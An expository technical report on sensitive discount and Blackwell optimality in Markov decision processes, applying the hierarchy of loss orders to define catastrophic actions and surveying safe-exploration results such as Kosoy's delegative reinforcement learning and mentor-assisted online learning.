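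The reason is that later coefficients are weighted sums of earlier ones. Each y_k after the bias is the previous one multiplied by −H, where H is the deviation matrix. With N states and m recurrent classes, H has rank N − m. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, every coefficient after order N − m is then a weighted sum of y₁ through y_(N−m). For k ≥ 1, ψ_k is the difference between the expected y_k after action a and after the policy's own action, so every ψ_k after order N − m is likewise a weighted sum of ψ₁ through ψ_(N−m). An action that ties with the policy's own action at every order up to N − m therefore ties at every order.

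For the new machine, the four states are "new", "working", "worn" and a state in which a delayed machine catches up. "Working" and "worn" are recurrent classes of one state each, so the bound is 4 − 2 = 2, although order 1 was already enough.

*Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost* (2012) gives N − 2 as the order of discount optimality that guarantees Blackwell optimality in a model with N states, which looks too low when there is only one recurrent class. Suppose a job is either unfinished or finished. Its owner can finish it at once and receive 1, or work slowly, receiving 0.5 per step with a one-half chance of finishing each time. The slow method takes two steps on average, so it also earns 1 in total and has the same gain and bias. But its discounted value is 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ), which is below 1 for every γ below 1. With two states, N − 2 is 0, yet the slow method is 0-discount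 optimal without being Blackwell optimal. The paper's procedure resolves the discrepancy because it solves the equations one order beyond the target optimality. The calculation therefore runs to order N − 1, where the quick method is better.

### Linear programming

A second way to find a Blackwell optimal policy is to use linear programming with a different number system. For a fixed discount factor, linear programming finds the best policy by maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Hordijk and colleagues use the same procedure but replace ordinary numbers with ratios of polynomials in ρ. They count a ratio as positive if it is positive for all sufficiently small ρ, which depends only on the signs of its first coefficients. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe the method as linear programming over Laurent series, since these ratios expand into such series.

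In this number system, 1/ρ is larger than every whole number, so no number of finite losses adds up to a loss of δ/ρ. Mathematicians call such a system non-Archimedean, after the principle of Archimedes that enough copies of any positive length exceed any other length. Under the sensitive criteria, that principle fails for losses of different orders.

The arithmetic is heavy. For the car-replacement problem in Howard's book, the table of the linear program has 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. Hordijk and colleagues estimate that the work in Miller and Veinott's method can grow with the seventh power of the number of states.

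O'Sullivan and Veinott found a polynomial-time method that moves up the hierarchy one order at a time and splits each move into three linear programs. Each program maximises either the reward collected before the process settles down or the reward per step. Grand-Clément and Petrik count 3(N+1) linear programs in total, or 15 for the four-state machine. In 2023 they knew of no available implementation of this method or of the one that uses Laurent series.

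### Averages instead of discounting

All these definitions use geometric discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor. Veinott also proposed criteria without discounting, and they produce the same ranking of losses, so the ranking is not just an artefact of geometric discounting.

Let V₁(T) be the expected total reward over the first T steps, undiscounted. Let V₂(T) be the sum V₁(1) + V₁(2) + … + V₁(T), let V₃(T) be the same running sum of V₂, and so on. A policy π* is n-average optimal if, for every policy π and every starting state,

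lim inf (1/T) [V_(n+2)(T; π*) − V_(n+2)(T; π)] ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

For n = −1, this compares average rewards per step. For n = 0, it compares total rewards averaged over all horizons up to T. This is the average overtaking criterion, which Jonsson derives from axioms. Denardo and Miller (*An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, 1968) confirmed Veinott's conjecture that there is always a stationary policy that is optimal by this criterion.

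This test classifies the mishaps as before. Wear lowers V₁(T) by δT, and dividing by T leaves δ, so wear fails at n = −1. A scratch lowers V₁(T) by c at every horizon, which becomes negligible after division by T, so it passes at n = −1. It fails at n = 0 because it lowers V₂(T) by cT. A postponed reward lowers V₁ by 1 at the first horizon only. This lowers V₂(T) by 1 at every horizon, so it passes at n = 0, but it lowers V₃(T) by T, so it fails at n = 1.

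Sladký proved that in finite MDPs the discounted and averaging criteria select exactly the same policies for every n, even when policies can change over time or depend on the whole history. (He numbers the averaging criteria one higher.) His proof measures every action against a stationary policy that solves all the nested equations, and shows that both criteria reduce to the same two conditions. The agent must give zero probability to any action whose loss has order n or lower. It may take actions whose loss has order n+1, but only so rarely that their average loss of that order per step tends to 0. The discounted criterion calculates this average with discounted weights and the averaging criterion with equal weights, but by a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, if one average tends to 0, so does the other.

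For gain optimality, these conditions let an operator keep making recoverable mistakes for ever, provided they become rare enough. An operator who scratches the machine at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on loses an unlimited amount of reward in total, but the average loss per step tends to zero. Wearing the machine out once, or taking even a one per cent risk of doing so, violates the first condition. Bias optimality doesn't permit even one scratch.

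Hordijk and Sladký extended the equivalence to countably many states in *Sensitive Optimality Criteria in Countable State Dynamic Programming*, but under an assumption that, in a finite model, amounts to requiring that one particular state be reachable from all the others under every stationary policy. A machine that can go to ruin doesn't satisfy this, because under careful running a working machine and a ruined one never reach a common state. Sladký's theorem for finite models doesn't need this assumption. Neither theorem covers other ways of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, which Dewanto and Gallagher set aside because it lacks the series.

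### The hierarchy in reinforcement learning

For nearly three decades the hierarchy was studied in dynamic programming, where the model is known and the task is to calculate the best policy. In reinforcement learning, a program must learn a good policy from the rewards it receives. In *Sensitive Discount Optimality*, Mahadevan (1996) observed that researchers in that field had worked with either discounted or average reward and had ignored the framework that connects them. He proposed sensitive discount optimality to link the two.

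A companion paper, *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, presents an algorithm for the second level, bias optimality. Existing average-reward algorithms could not guarantee bias optimality, which requires solving at least two nested equations. Mahadevan's algorithm learns a model of its environment and solves for a bias-optimal policy. He tested it on a queue in which the program decides which customers to admit, and it used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimized only gain. He also noted that when every policy being compared eventually reaches a goal and stays there, bias optimality selects those that get there at the lowest cost.

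Later work addresses higher levels of the hierarchy. Schneckenreither calls an algorithm near-Blackwell-optimal if it always finds bias-optimal policies and could in principle continue to any order, limited only by the computer's rounding errors. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Among the policies with the highest rate of correct answers, a Blackwell optimal one gives the shortest responses on average. If a correct answer earns a single reward when it is complete, the success rate is the coefficient of order 0 and the delay first matters at order 1, so a policy that saved time by answering less accurately would rank lower at order 0.

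Lexicographic rankings make learning difficult because estimates are never exact. Boone and Tuynman give an example in which one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and the other 2 + θ, while the first has the higher immediate reward. The first policy is the only bias-optimal one if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better for any positive θ. No amount of data can prove that θ is exactly 0, and a program that uses its estimates as if they were exact will keep ranking the policies by chance errors in the gain. Their algorithm therefore treats actions as tied at one order when their estimated difference is small, and compares them at the next order. The tolerance shrinks as data accumulate, in proportion to t^(−1/4) after t steps.

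With this tolerance, the probability that the algorithm recommends a wrong policy tends to 0 at every order of the hierarchy. However, Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can certify its answer after a finite time only if exactly one policy solves the nested equations for orders −1 and 0, whatever the target order of optimality. They also have to assume a communicating MDP, because their algorithm explores by choosing actions at random and would eventually ruin any machine that can be ruined.

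*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies models in which a policy can have several recurrent classes, as it does when a machine can go to ruin. It outlines an approximate way to reach the second level, bias optimality, in these models. The method first estimates the best gain and bias, then uses them to build a modified MDP. If the estimates are accurate enough, a policy with the best gain in the modified MDP should be close to bias optimal in the original.

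## How does the order of a loss become a definition of catastrophe?

Kosoy (2017) defines an action as catastrophic if taking it once causes a loss of order −1, even when the agent acts optimally afterward. In a finite MDP, this happens exactly when the action lowers the expected value of the best gain still available. The definition applies to single actions, and a policy can avoid every catastrophic action and still earn nothing.

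### Kosoy's sets of actions

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy works with two normalised values. V(s) is the highest value that any policy can attain from state s. Q(s, a) is the highest value the agent can attain if it takes action a first:

Q(s, a) = (1−γ) r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. For γ close enough to 1, a single policy is optimal, so V and Q are ratios of polynomials with finite limits. They therefore expand in ordinary powers of 1−γ:

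Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Q₁(s, a)(1−γ) + Q₂(s, a)(1−γ)² + …

The set A⁰(s) contains the actions with the highest Q₀. The set A¹(s) contains the members of A⁰(s) with the highest Q₁, and in general A^(k+1)(s) contains the members of A^k(s) with the highest Qₖ₊₁. An action is catastrophic if it lies outside A⁰(s). In a sequel, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, Kosoy writes the coefficients as derivatives at γ = 1, which multiplies every coefficient of order k by k! and leaves the sets unchanged.

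The five mishaps of the working machine have simple expansions. For example, a breakdown that starts now gives a reward of 0 for L steps and 1 per step afterwards, so its normalised value is γ^L.

| Action | Normalised value, with the best running afterwards | First set without it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | none |
| Postponement | 1 − (1−γ)² | A² |
| Scratch | 1 − c(1−γ) | A¹ |
| Breakdown | γ^L = 1 − L(1−γ) + … | A¹ |
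| Wear | 1 − δ | A⁰ |
| Ruin | 0 | A⁰ |

Ruin and wear are therefore catastrophic, and the other three mishaps are not.

Kosoy describes a catastrophic action as one that loses value to "zeroth order", counting powers of 1−γ in the normalised value. This report uses the ordinary discounted value, which is the normalised value divided by 1−γ, so every order is one lower and her zeroth order is order −1 here. An action belongs to A^k(s) if taking it once causes a loss of order k or higher, or no loss. A scratch, with a loss of order 0, is in A⁰ but not A¹, and a postponement, with a loss of order 1, is in A¹ but not A².

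### Catastrophe as a fall in the best gain

Let g*(s) be the best gain that any policy can achieve from s. As γ approaches 1, V(s) tends to g*(s), because a Blackwell optimal policy attains V(s) and its normalised value tends to its gain. In the formula for Q, the reward term (1−γ) r(s, a) vanishes and the factor γ tends to 1, which leaves

Q₀(s, a) = E[g*(s′)].

At every discount factor, V(s) is the largest of the values Q(s, a), so the largest Q₀(s, a) is g*(s). An action is therefore catastrophic exactly when

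E[g*(s′)] < g*(s).

The loss of discounted value then grows as the difference between the two sides divided by 1−γ. This difference is 1 for ruin and δ for wear.

As in the first of the nested equations, the immediate reward does not affect whether a harm is catastrophic. A scratch that reduces reward by a million is not catastrophic if the machine can still get as much reward per step afterwards as before. Wear is catastrophic because it lowers the reward the machine can get per step from then on, even if the careless step that caused it yields a reward of a million.

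Whether an action is catastrophic depends on the expected best gain. Suppose a careless action leaves the machine intact with probability 0.99 and ruins it otherwise. The expected best gain falls from 1 to 0.99, so the action is catastrophic, and its loss grows at the same rate as the loss from wear that is certain to lower the gain by 0.01. Suppose instead that the owner can swap the machine for an experimental one that is equally likely to earn 2 per step for ever or 0 per step for ever. The expected best gain is still 1, so the swap is not catastrophic, even though half the time the new machine earns nothing.

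In her 2019 paper, Kosoy describes A⁰(s) as the actions that do not enter traps. The swap shows that this description holds only on average. Her proof uses the exact statement that the best attainable gain is a martingale as long as the agent chooses from A⁰. This means its expected value at the next step equals its present value, though it can rise or fall on any particular run.

A missed opportunity can also be catastrophic. If the experimental machine's good outcome were 2.1 per step instead of 2, the swap would have an expected gain of 1.05. An owner who refused a one-time offer would lower the best gain from 1.05 to 1, which is as catastrophic as wearing out a machine by 0.05 per step. If the offer stayed open, refusing it today would cause only a loss of order 0. But where a disaster threatens at a constant rate, every delay in removing the threat is catastrophic, which is why Kosoy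 relaxed her demands on the advisor in the sequel.

### Returning to the earlier state

After a catastrophic action, no policy can guarantee a return to the state where the agent took it. Suppose instead that from every possible next state some policy led back to s with certainty. The agent could return to s and then follow the best policy from there. The detour would last a finite number of steps, so it would not change the long-run average, and the best gain from each next state would be at least g*(s). The expected best gain would therefore not have fallen, and the action would not have been catastrophic.

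An agent can still be likely to return to its earlier state after a catastrophic action, as when the careless action has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the machine intact. It may also be unable to return after an action that is not catastrophic, such as permanently moving the machine to an equally profitable factory.

In a communicating MDP, no action is catastrophic. The agent can get from any state to any target state along some path with positive probability. If it always takes the next action on a shortest such path, then wherever it starts, it has at least some fixed chance p > 0 of arriving within N steps, where N is the number of states. The chance that it has not arrived after mN steps is at most (1−p)^m, which tends to 0 as m grows, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The best gain from any state is therefore at least the best gain from any other, so all states have the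 same best gain and no action can lower it.

The best gain is also the same in every state under a slightly weaker condition. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) defines an MDP as weakly communicating if it consists of a group of states that are all accessible from one another, plus states that are transient under every policy. The new machine meets this condition if its operator can choose only a careful, delayed or rough start, because all three lead to the same working state and the machine can never be new again. Adding the overdriven start breaks the condition, because a worn machine and a working one can never turn into each other.

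Where no action is catastrophic, the largest loss that a single action can cause has order 0. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) measures it by the Bellman gap,

Δ(s, a) = g*(s) + b*(s) − r(s, a) − E[b*(s′)],

where b* is the bias of a bias-optimal policy. For a working machine that can only be scratched, break down or suffer a postponement, careful running has a gap of 0 and a scratch has a gap of c. A breakdown brings in nothing now and leaves L−1 further steps of repair, a state with a bias of −(L−1), so its gap is 1 + (L−1) = L. A postponement also brings in nothing now, but the extra reward at the next step gives the next state a bias of 1, so its gap is 0. In a communicating MDP, A⁰ contains every action and A¹ contains the actions with a gap of 0.

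Gaps are never negative in a communicating MDP, but they can be in other MDPs. An overdriven start earns 6 now and leads to a worn machine with a bias of 0, so its gap is 1 + 0 − 6 − 0 = −5. Judged by the gap alone, it looks 5 better than a careful start, because the gap omits the permanent fall in gain. An agent that ranks actions by their gaps must therefore exclude the catastrophic actions first.

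Kosoy's 2019 paper also gives an approximate upper bound on the loss from a non-catastrophic error, which she calls nonfatal. The bound is the maximum rate at which the normalised value V changes with γ, across all states and all discount factors from the current one up to 1. In her models the reward depends only on the state, so a breakdown takes effect at the next step. A machine that needs L steps of repair has a normalised value of γ^L, which changes at a rate of at most L. This agrees with the loss from the breakdown, which tends to L. For any given MDP, the bound stays finite as γ approaches 1, but it can be arbitrarily large if repair is slow enough.

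### From single actions to whole policies

An agent's regret is the discounted sum of the losses caused by its individual actions. Let v*(s) be the highest discounted value from s, and let ℓ(s, a) be the amount by which the value falls short of v*(s) if the agent takes action a and behaves optimally afterwards. Then

v*(s₀) − v(π, s₀) = E[ℓ(s₀, a₀) + γ ℓ(s₁, a₁) + γ² ℓ(s₂, a₂) + …].

The proof begins by writing v*(s₀) as the sum of γ^t [v*(s_t) − γ v*(s_(t+1))] over all t, in which everything but v*(s₀) cancels. We then subtract the sum of the discounted rewards γ^t r_t from both sides and take expectations. The left side becomes the regret. On the right, each bracket becomes v*(s_t) − r_t − γ v*(s_(t+1)), whose expected value given s_t and a_t is ℓ(s_t, a_t).

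Kosoy proved this for MDPs in 2019, but she had already used it in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a post about environments that need not be MDPs. Allamigeon and colleagues use a version known as the performance difference lemma, which compares any two stationary policies, and cite a 1974 paper by Veinott for it. Kosoy's version also covers policies that depend on the whole history, as a learning agent's policy does.

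Repeating a mistake forever lowers the order of the loss by one and no more, whether or not the policy is stationary. If every action causes a loss of order k, the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the regret has order k−1.

An operator who scratches the machine at every step, losing 0.01 each time, loses as much in total as one who wears it out once with δ = 0.01, but only the second takes a catastrophic action. The first can stop at any time and earn 1 per step from then on, while the second will keep losing 0.01 per step whatever he does. In the sum above, the first operator's loss is 0.01 at every step, while the second's is 0.01/(1−γ) at the first step and zero afterwards, because he makes the best possible use of the worn machine.

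Repeated breakdowns can lose as much income as ruin. An operator who causes a breakdown whenever the machine works earns 0 at every step, even though running the machine carefully would restore the full income after at most L−1 steps.

Kosoy illustrates the point with a multi-armed bandit, a model with a single state and several actions, like a row of slot machines. Pulling a lever doesn't affect what later pulls can earn, so every action is safe. But if there are two levers, one paying 1 and the other 0, an agent that chooses at random loses half of the possible income forever. Her regret theorem therefore requires the advisor to have some minimum probability of choosing an optimal action, as well as to avoid catastrophic ones. Even then, an agent that always deferred to the advisor could do as badly as the random one. Plaut and colleagues likewise note that avoiding catastrophe in a particular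 MDP is not generally enough to get high reward in it.

The later sets give stronger guarantees. If an agent always chooses from A¹, each action's loss has order 1 or higher, so the agent's regret has order 0 or higher and the agent is gain optimal. If it always chooses from A², it is bias optimal. The same shift by one order between loss and regret appears in the nested equations.

Choosing from A¹ is sufficient for gain optimality but not necessary. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the closely related observation that a policy satisfying the Bellman optimality equations is gain optimal, but that the converse is false in general. For example, an operator might run a working machine with care but scratch it at every step of a repair. The machine is broken only if it started that way, so the scratches eventually stop and the gain is 1, even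 though each scratch lies outside A¹.

Catastrophic actions are the exception to the repetition argument, because no agent can keep taking them forever. In a finite MDP, each catastrophic action lowers the expected best gain by at least some fixed amount, and no action raises it. If the best gain starts at 1 and can't fall below 0, and each catastrophic action lowers its expected value by at least 0.01, then any policy takes at most 100 catastrophic actions in expectation.

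*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* notes that the best gain is constant on each recurrent class of a stationary policy. Such a policy can therefore take catastrophic actions only in transient states.

Many cases lie between taking an action once and taking it at every step. Suppose an operator scratches the machine at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and loses 5 each time. The total loss grows like (1−γ)^(−1/2), so it has order −1/2. At γ = 0.9999 it is about 441, compared with 50,000 for scratching at every step and 100 for wear of 0.01 per step. The wear causes the larger loss only when 1/(1−γ) exceeds about 196,000 steps. Since the order is above −1, the operator still attains the best gain. We can hope for regret of such an intermediate order from an agent that must make mistakes to learn but makes them ever more rarely.

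### Which intuitions the definition respects

The definition agrees with the intuition that a mistake is recoverable if acting well afterwards can restore the ability to earn. It also attributes a permanent loss to one action. If a machine is ruined beyond repair, its owner doesn't commit a new catastrophe every day, even though the income is missing every day. The definition also distinguishes a bad habit from a bad deed, since a person can give up the habit.

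This definition differs from ordinary usage because it ignores the size of a one-off harm. *Learning with catastrophes* describes a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Whether this is catastrophic in Kosoy's sense depends on how the modeller writes the rewards. If the collision carries a single penalty, the loss has order 0, however large the penalty is. If regulators also take the car off the road permanently, and it would otherwise have kept earning rewards, the loss has order −1 because of the lost journeys, not the harm to the pedestrian.

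A reader of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* noticed a similar gap in its definition of an avoidable event. Roughly, Kosoy called an event avoidable if an agent could avoid it for a long time while keeping most of the attainable value. The reader pointed out that being hit in the face with a brick before round 3 would count as avoidable even for an agent that was certain to be hit at round 2 and could have dodged. The blow does no lasting damage to the agent's utility, so its share of the total vanishes as the agent becomes more patient. A modeller who wants to rule out such a blow altogether has to forbid it separately or give it permanent consequences.

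## Can an agent learn without causing a permanent loss?

An agent that knows nothing about its environment and learns only by trial and error can't tell which untried action would ruin it, so no such learning method does well in every environment. The agent can do much better if it can hand decisions to an advisor that never takes a catastrophic action. Even then, the best proven bounds allow a loss that grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, though more slowly than a permanent loss would.

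### Two environments that look the same

In Kosoy's example of a trap, described earlier, action a earns 1 per step and action b ends all earnings for good. Consider a second environment that is identical except that a and b are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so it takes a with the same probability p in both. Its first action therefore triggers the trap with probability 1−p in the first environment and p in the second. Its normalised losses are at least γ(1−p) and γp, which sum to γ, so at least one loss is γ/2 or more. In ordinary discounted value, that is a loss of at least γ/(2(1−γ)), which has order −1.

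Prior beliefs help only if they are right. An agent that is 90 per cent sure that b is the trap will take a, and in the second environment, where a is the trap, it loses all income after the first step. Even by its own beliefs, its expected loss is a tenth of its future income.

In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Caution doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an operator can safely earn 0.5 per step with a machine that has an untested setting, which will either raise earnings to 1 per step forever or ruin the machine. An operator who never tries a good setting loses 0.5 per step forever, as does one who tries a bad setting. Waiting yields no information, because the operator's experience is identical in both cases until the first try. The best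 the operator can do is randomise, which limits the larger expected loss to about 0.25 per step.

### Assumptions that remove the trap

Theorists usually avoid the problem by changing the model. One way is to reset the environment to its starting state after every episode of, say, 1,000 steps. An agent that ruins the machine then loses at most 1,000 in reward, however patient it is, so ruining it once causes a loss of order 0 instead of −1.

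Another way is to compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present position. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent that has entered Hell succeeds by that standard, because all actions are equally good there. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to meet such standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of trying the ruinous action at each step, the machine has about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

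A third way is to assume a communicating MDP, as Boone and Tuynman do, so that no action is catastrophic. Regret bounds then often depend on the span of the bias, which is the difference between the highest and lowest state biases under the best policy. For the machine that breaks down by chance, with biases of 0.8 and −3.2, the span is 4. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives bounds whose lower-order terms depend optimally on this span, and proves that an algorithm with prior knowledge can achieve better bounds than one without it.

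The algorithms avoid losses of order −1 only because the models contain no action that causes one, so none of these guarantees applies to a machine that can be ruined beyond repair.

Some researchers keep the trap and give the agent prior knowledge instead. Plaut and colleagues survey work in which some agents know exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, while others start with a known safe policy and get periodic resets. Kosoy considers prior knowledge a modest requirement for any task that people can already do. The hard part is giving that knowledge to the algorithm, since much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down, so she lets the agent ask for it.

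### An agent that delegates

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has an extra action that delegates to an advisor. When it does this, the advisor chooses an ordinary action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees both the advisor's choice and the resulting state.

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each specifies the transition probabilities and also the advisor's behaviour, meaning the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. The rewards of the states are known. Kosoy requires two things of the advisor in every state:

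- It takes only actions from A⁰, the actions that are not catastrophic.
- It takes some Blackwell optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The advisor can otherwise be very poor. For example, an advisor that scratches the machine 98 per cent of the time and runs it carefully the other 2 per cent meets both conditions for ε = 0.01.

The first condition turns the advisor's behaviour into evidence about safety. If the advisor ever takes an action in some state, that action is not catastrophic there, and the agent can learn this without trying the action itself. The algorithm works as follows:

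1. The agent begins by considering all N hypotheses equally likely.
2. Every m steps, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans to follow a Blackwell optimal policy for that hypothesis. This technique is called posterior sampling.
3. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take the planned action in this state according to any one of them, the agent delegates instead.
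4. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the m steps on actions that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and delegates when no such action exists. Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could rule out an action.

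The algorithm solves the problem of the two environments. An advisor that meets the conditions always takes a in the first environment and b in the second. Suppose the first environment is the real one. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the planned action is unacceptable under the other, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the second hypothesis. After this single delegation, the agent takes a by itself and has lost nothing.

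In general, Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by how much information each one provides. Suppose the agent delegates because its hypotheses disagree about its planned action. According to the hypothesis it is following, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε, but according to another, the advisor never takes it. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below η, so both have probability at least η, and watching the advisor provides information of at least order ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

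### How much the delegating agent can lose

Kosoy's theorem bounds the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses that might be true, by a constant C times

ηN + t̄/m + √((1−γ)m ln N/η) + (1−γ)m ln N (1/ε + |A|)/η².

Here |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ is roughly the cost of the worst non-catastrophic error, averaged over the hypotheses. The discount factor must be above the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis. Each term has a different cause:

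- The agent may discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most about ηN. It might then do anything, including ruin the machine.
- Each period of m steps may leave the agent in a worse state than the best policy would have reached. As long as it has taken only non-catastrophic actions, this costs about t̄ per period, and about 1/((1−γ)m) periods fall within the agent's horizon.
- The agent may follow a wrong hypothesis. If this costs it reward, the rewards themselves are evidence against the hypothesis, so the mistake can't continue for long.
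- The advisor may act badly when the agent delegates.

A smaller η makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but it increases the third and fourth terms. Kosoy balances the terms by letting η shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4) and m grow like (1−γ)^(−1/4). All four terms, and therefore the bound on normalised regret, then shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4).

Dividing by 1−γ gives an ordinary discounted loss of order −3/4 at worst, which lies between a permanent loss (order −1) and a one-off loss (order 0). If we ignore constants, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps could lose 1,000 steps' worth of reward, and one with a horizon of 100 million steps could lose a million steps' worth. The loss grows with the horizon, but it falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent of the total reward the agent could have obtained.

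The bound has order −3/4, but its first term allows a small chance of ruin, so the agent's mistakes may not all be recoverable. If that chance is (1−γ)^(1/4), the expected loss from ruin is (1−γ)^(1/4)/(1−γ), which also has order −3/4. The agent's parameters depend on the discount factor it is designed for. A more patient agent uses a smaller η and has a smaller bound on its chance of ruin, but this bound is above zero for every agent. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any one of these agents attains the best long-run average.

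The constants matter too. The full bound is proportional to

(N⁶ ln N (1/ε + |A|)(t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

With 10 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9, this factor is about 129. Even if C were 1, the horizon would have to exceed about 276 million steps for the bound to fall below the trivial limit of 100 per cent.

Delegation becomes rare much sooner. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1−γ)^(−1/4), so an agent that looks ten thousand times further ahead needs only about ten times as many delegations.

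### The objection about ergodic environments

A reader of the 2017 version of this theorem objected that it seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the process keeps returning to every state whatever the agent does. If so, the result would matter little here, because an ergodic MDP has no catastrophic actions and the advisor's first condition would exclude nothing.

One of the proofs discards every state the agent can't reach from its starting point. The reader who objected to this step pointed out that it might leave only one state, but the states that remain need not be reachable from each other. For example, an agent that starts with a working machine can reach both "working" and "ruined", so both states stay in the model, even though the agent can't get from "ruined" back to "working". The pair of environments with actions a and b also meets the theorem's conditions, and neither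 environment is ergodic.

Some standard regret bounds, such as those for communicating MDPs, do not require resets. In the 2019 paper, Kosoy writes that most known bounds either use episodes or assume that there are no traps.

### When no state occurs twice

Kosoy's agent has finitely many states and hypotheses. But a surgeon or a driver never meets exactly the same situation twice, so an agent doing their work needs a way to apply advice about one situation to another.

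*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* begins with a simpler problem, in which the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input of n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in all T rounds. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

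As the number of rounds T grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help should fall to zero. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round tend to zero, which is too weak here. If an agent has a 1/T chance of catastrophe in each round, its average risk tends to zero as T grows, but its chance of surviving all T rounds is only about 37 per cent.

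The paper assumes "local generalization" so that the agent can transfer knowledge between inputs. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for a similar input x′ when the real input is x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between them. For example, a doctor would probably treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray the same way.

This assumption is not enough. The paper proves that an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. The safe action can therefore differ from section to section without violating local generalization.

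Suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and at most 1,000 questions. The agent has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's policy in this example can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper therefore also assumes that the policy comes from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, it is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension and for the inputs not to be too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible way.

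The algorithm uses a standard learning method that gives less weight to policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. The agent also asks for help whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. This limits the risk of each mistake to L times a small distance.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

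*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* ends by asking whether an agent can also earn high reward in a non-communicating MDP, without resets and while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues answered yes in 2025, using the same two safeguards.

The proof divides the agent's regret into two parts: the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states.

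The important step is to bound the first part. The agent never observes the payoffs in the catastrophe problem, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore choose the payoffs afterwards to represent the chance of ending up in any given set of good states. At each step, then, the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in such a set. If its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, its regret in the MDP is at most (T+1)R. R shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so this bound grows roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T.

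The table compares the two results, using T for the agent's horizon and leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many, each described by n numbers |
| Prior knowledge | N hypotheses, one of them true | A class of policies that includes the mentor's |
| Demands on the helper | Only actions from A⁰, and a Blackwell optimal one with probability above ε | No minimum quality, but similar states must allow similar actions |
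| Standard of comparison | The best policy | The mentor |
| Bound on the loss | T^(3/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Requests for help | T^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), if the states stay within a bounded region |

For permanent losses, the most important difference between the two results is the standard of comparison. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor, because it learns from the advisor which actions are safe and then works out for itself which of them is best. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's performance, so an agent that follows its mentor into ruin has no regret. Their theorem therefore protects the agent from permanent losses only to the extent that the mentor avoids them.

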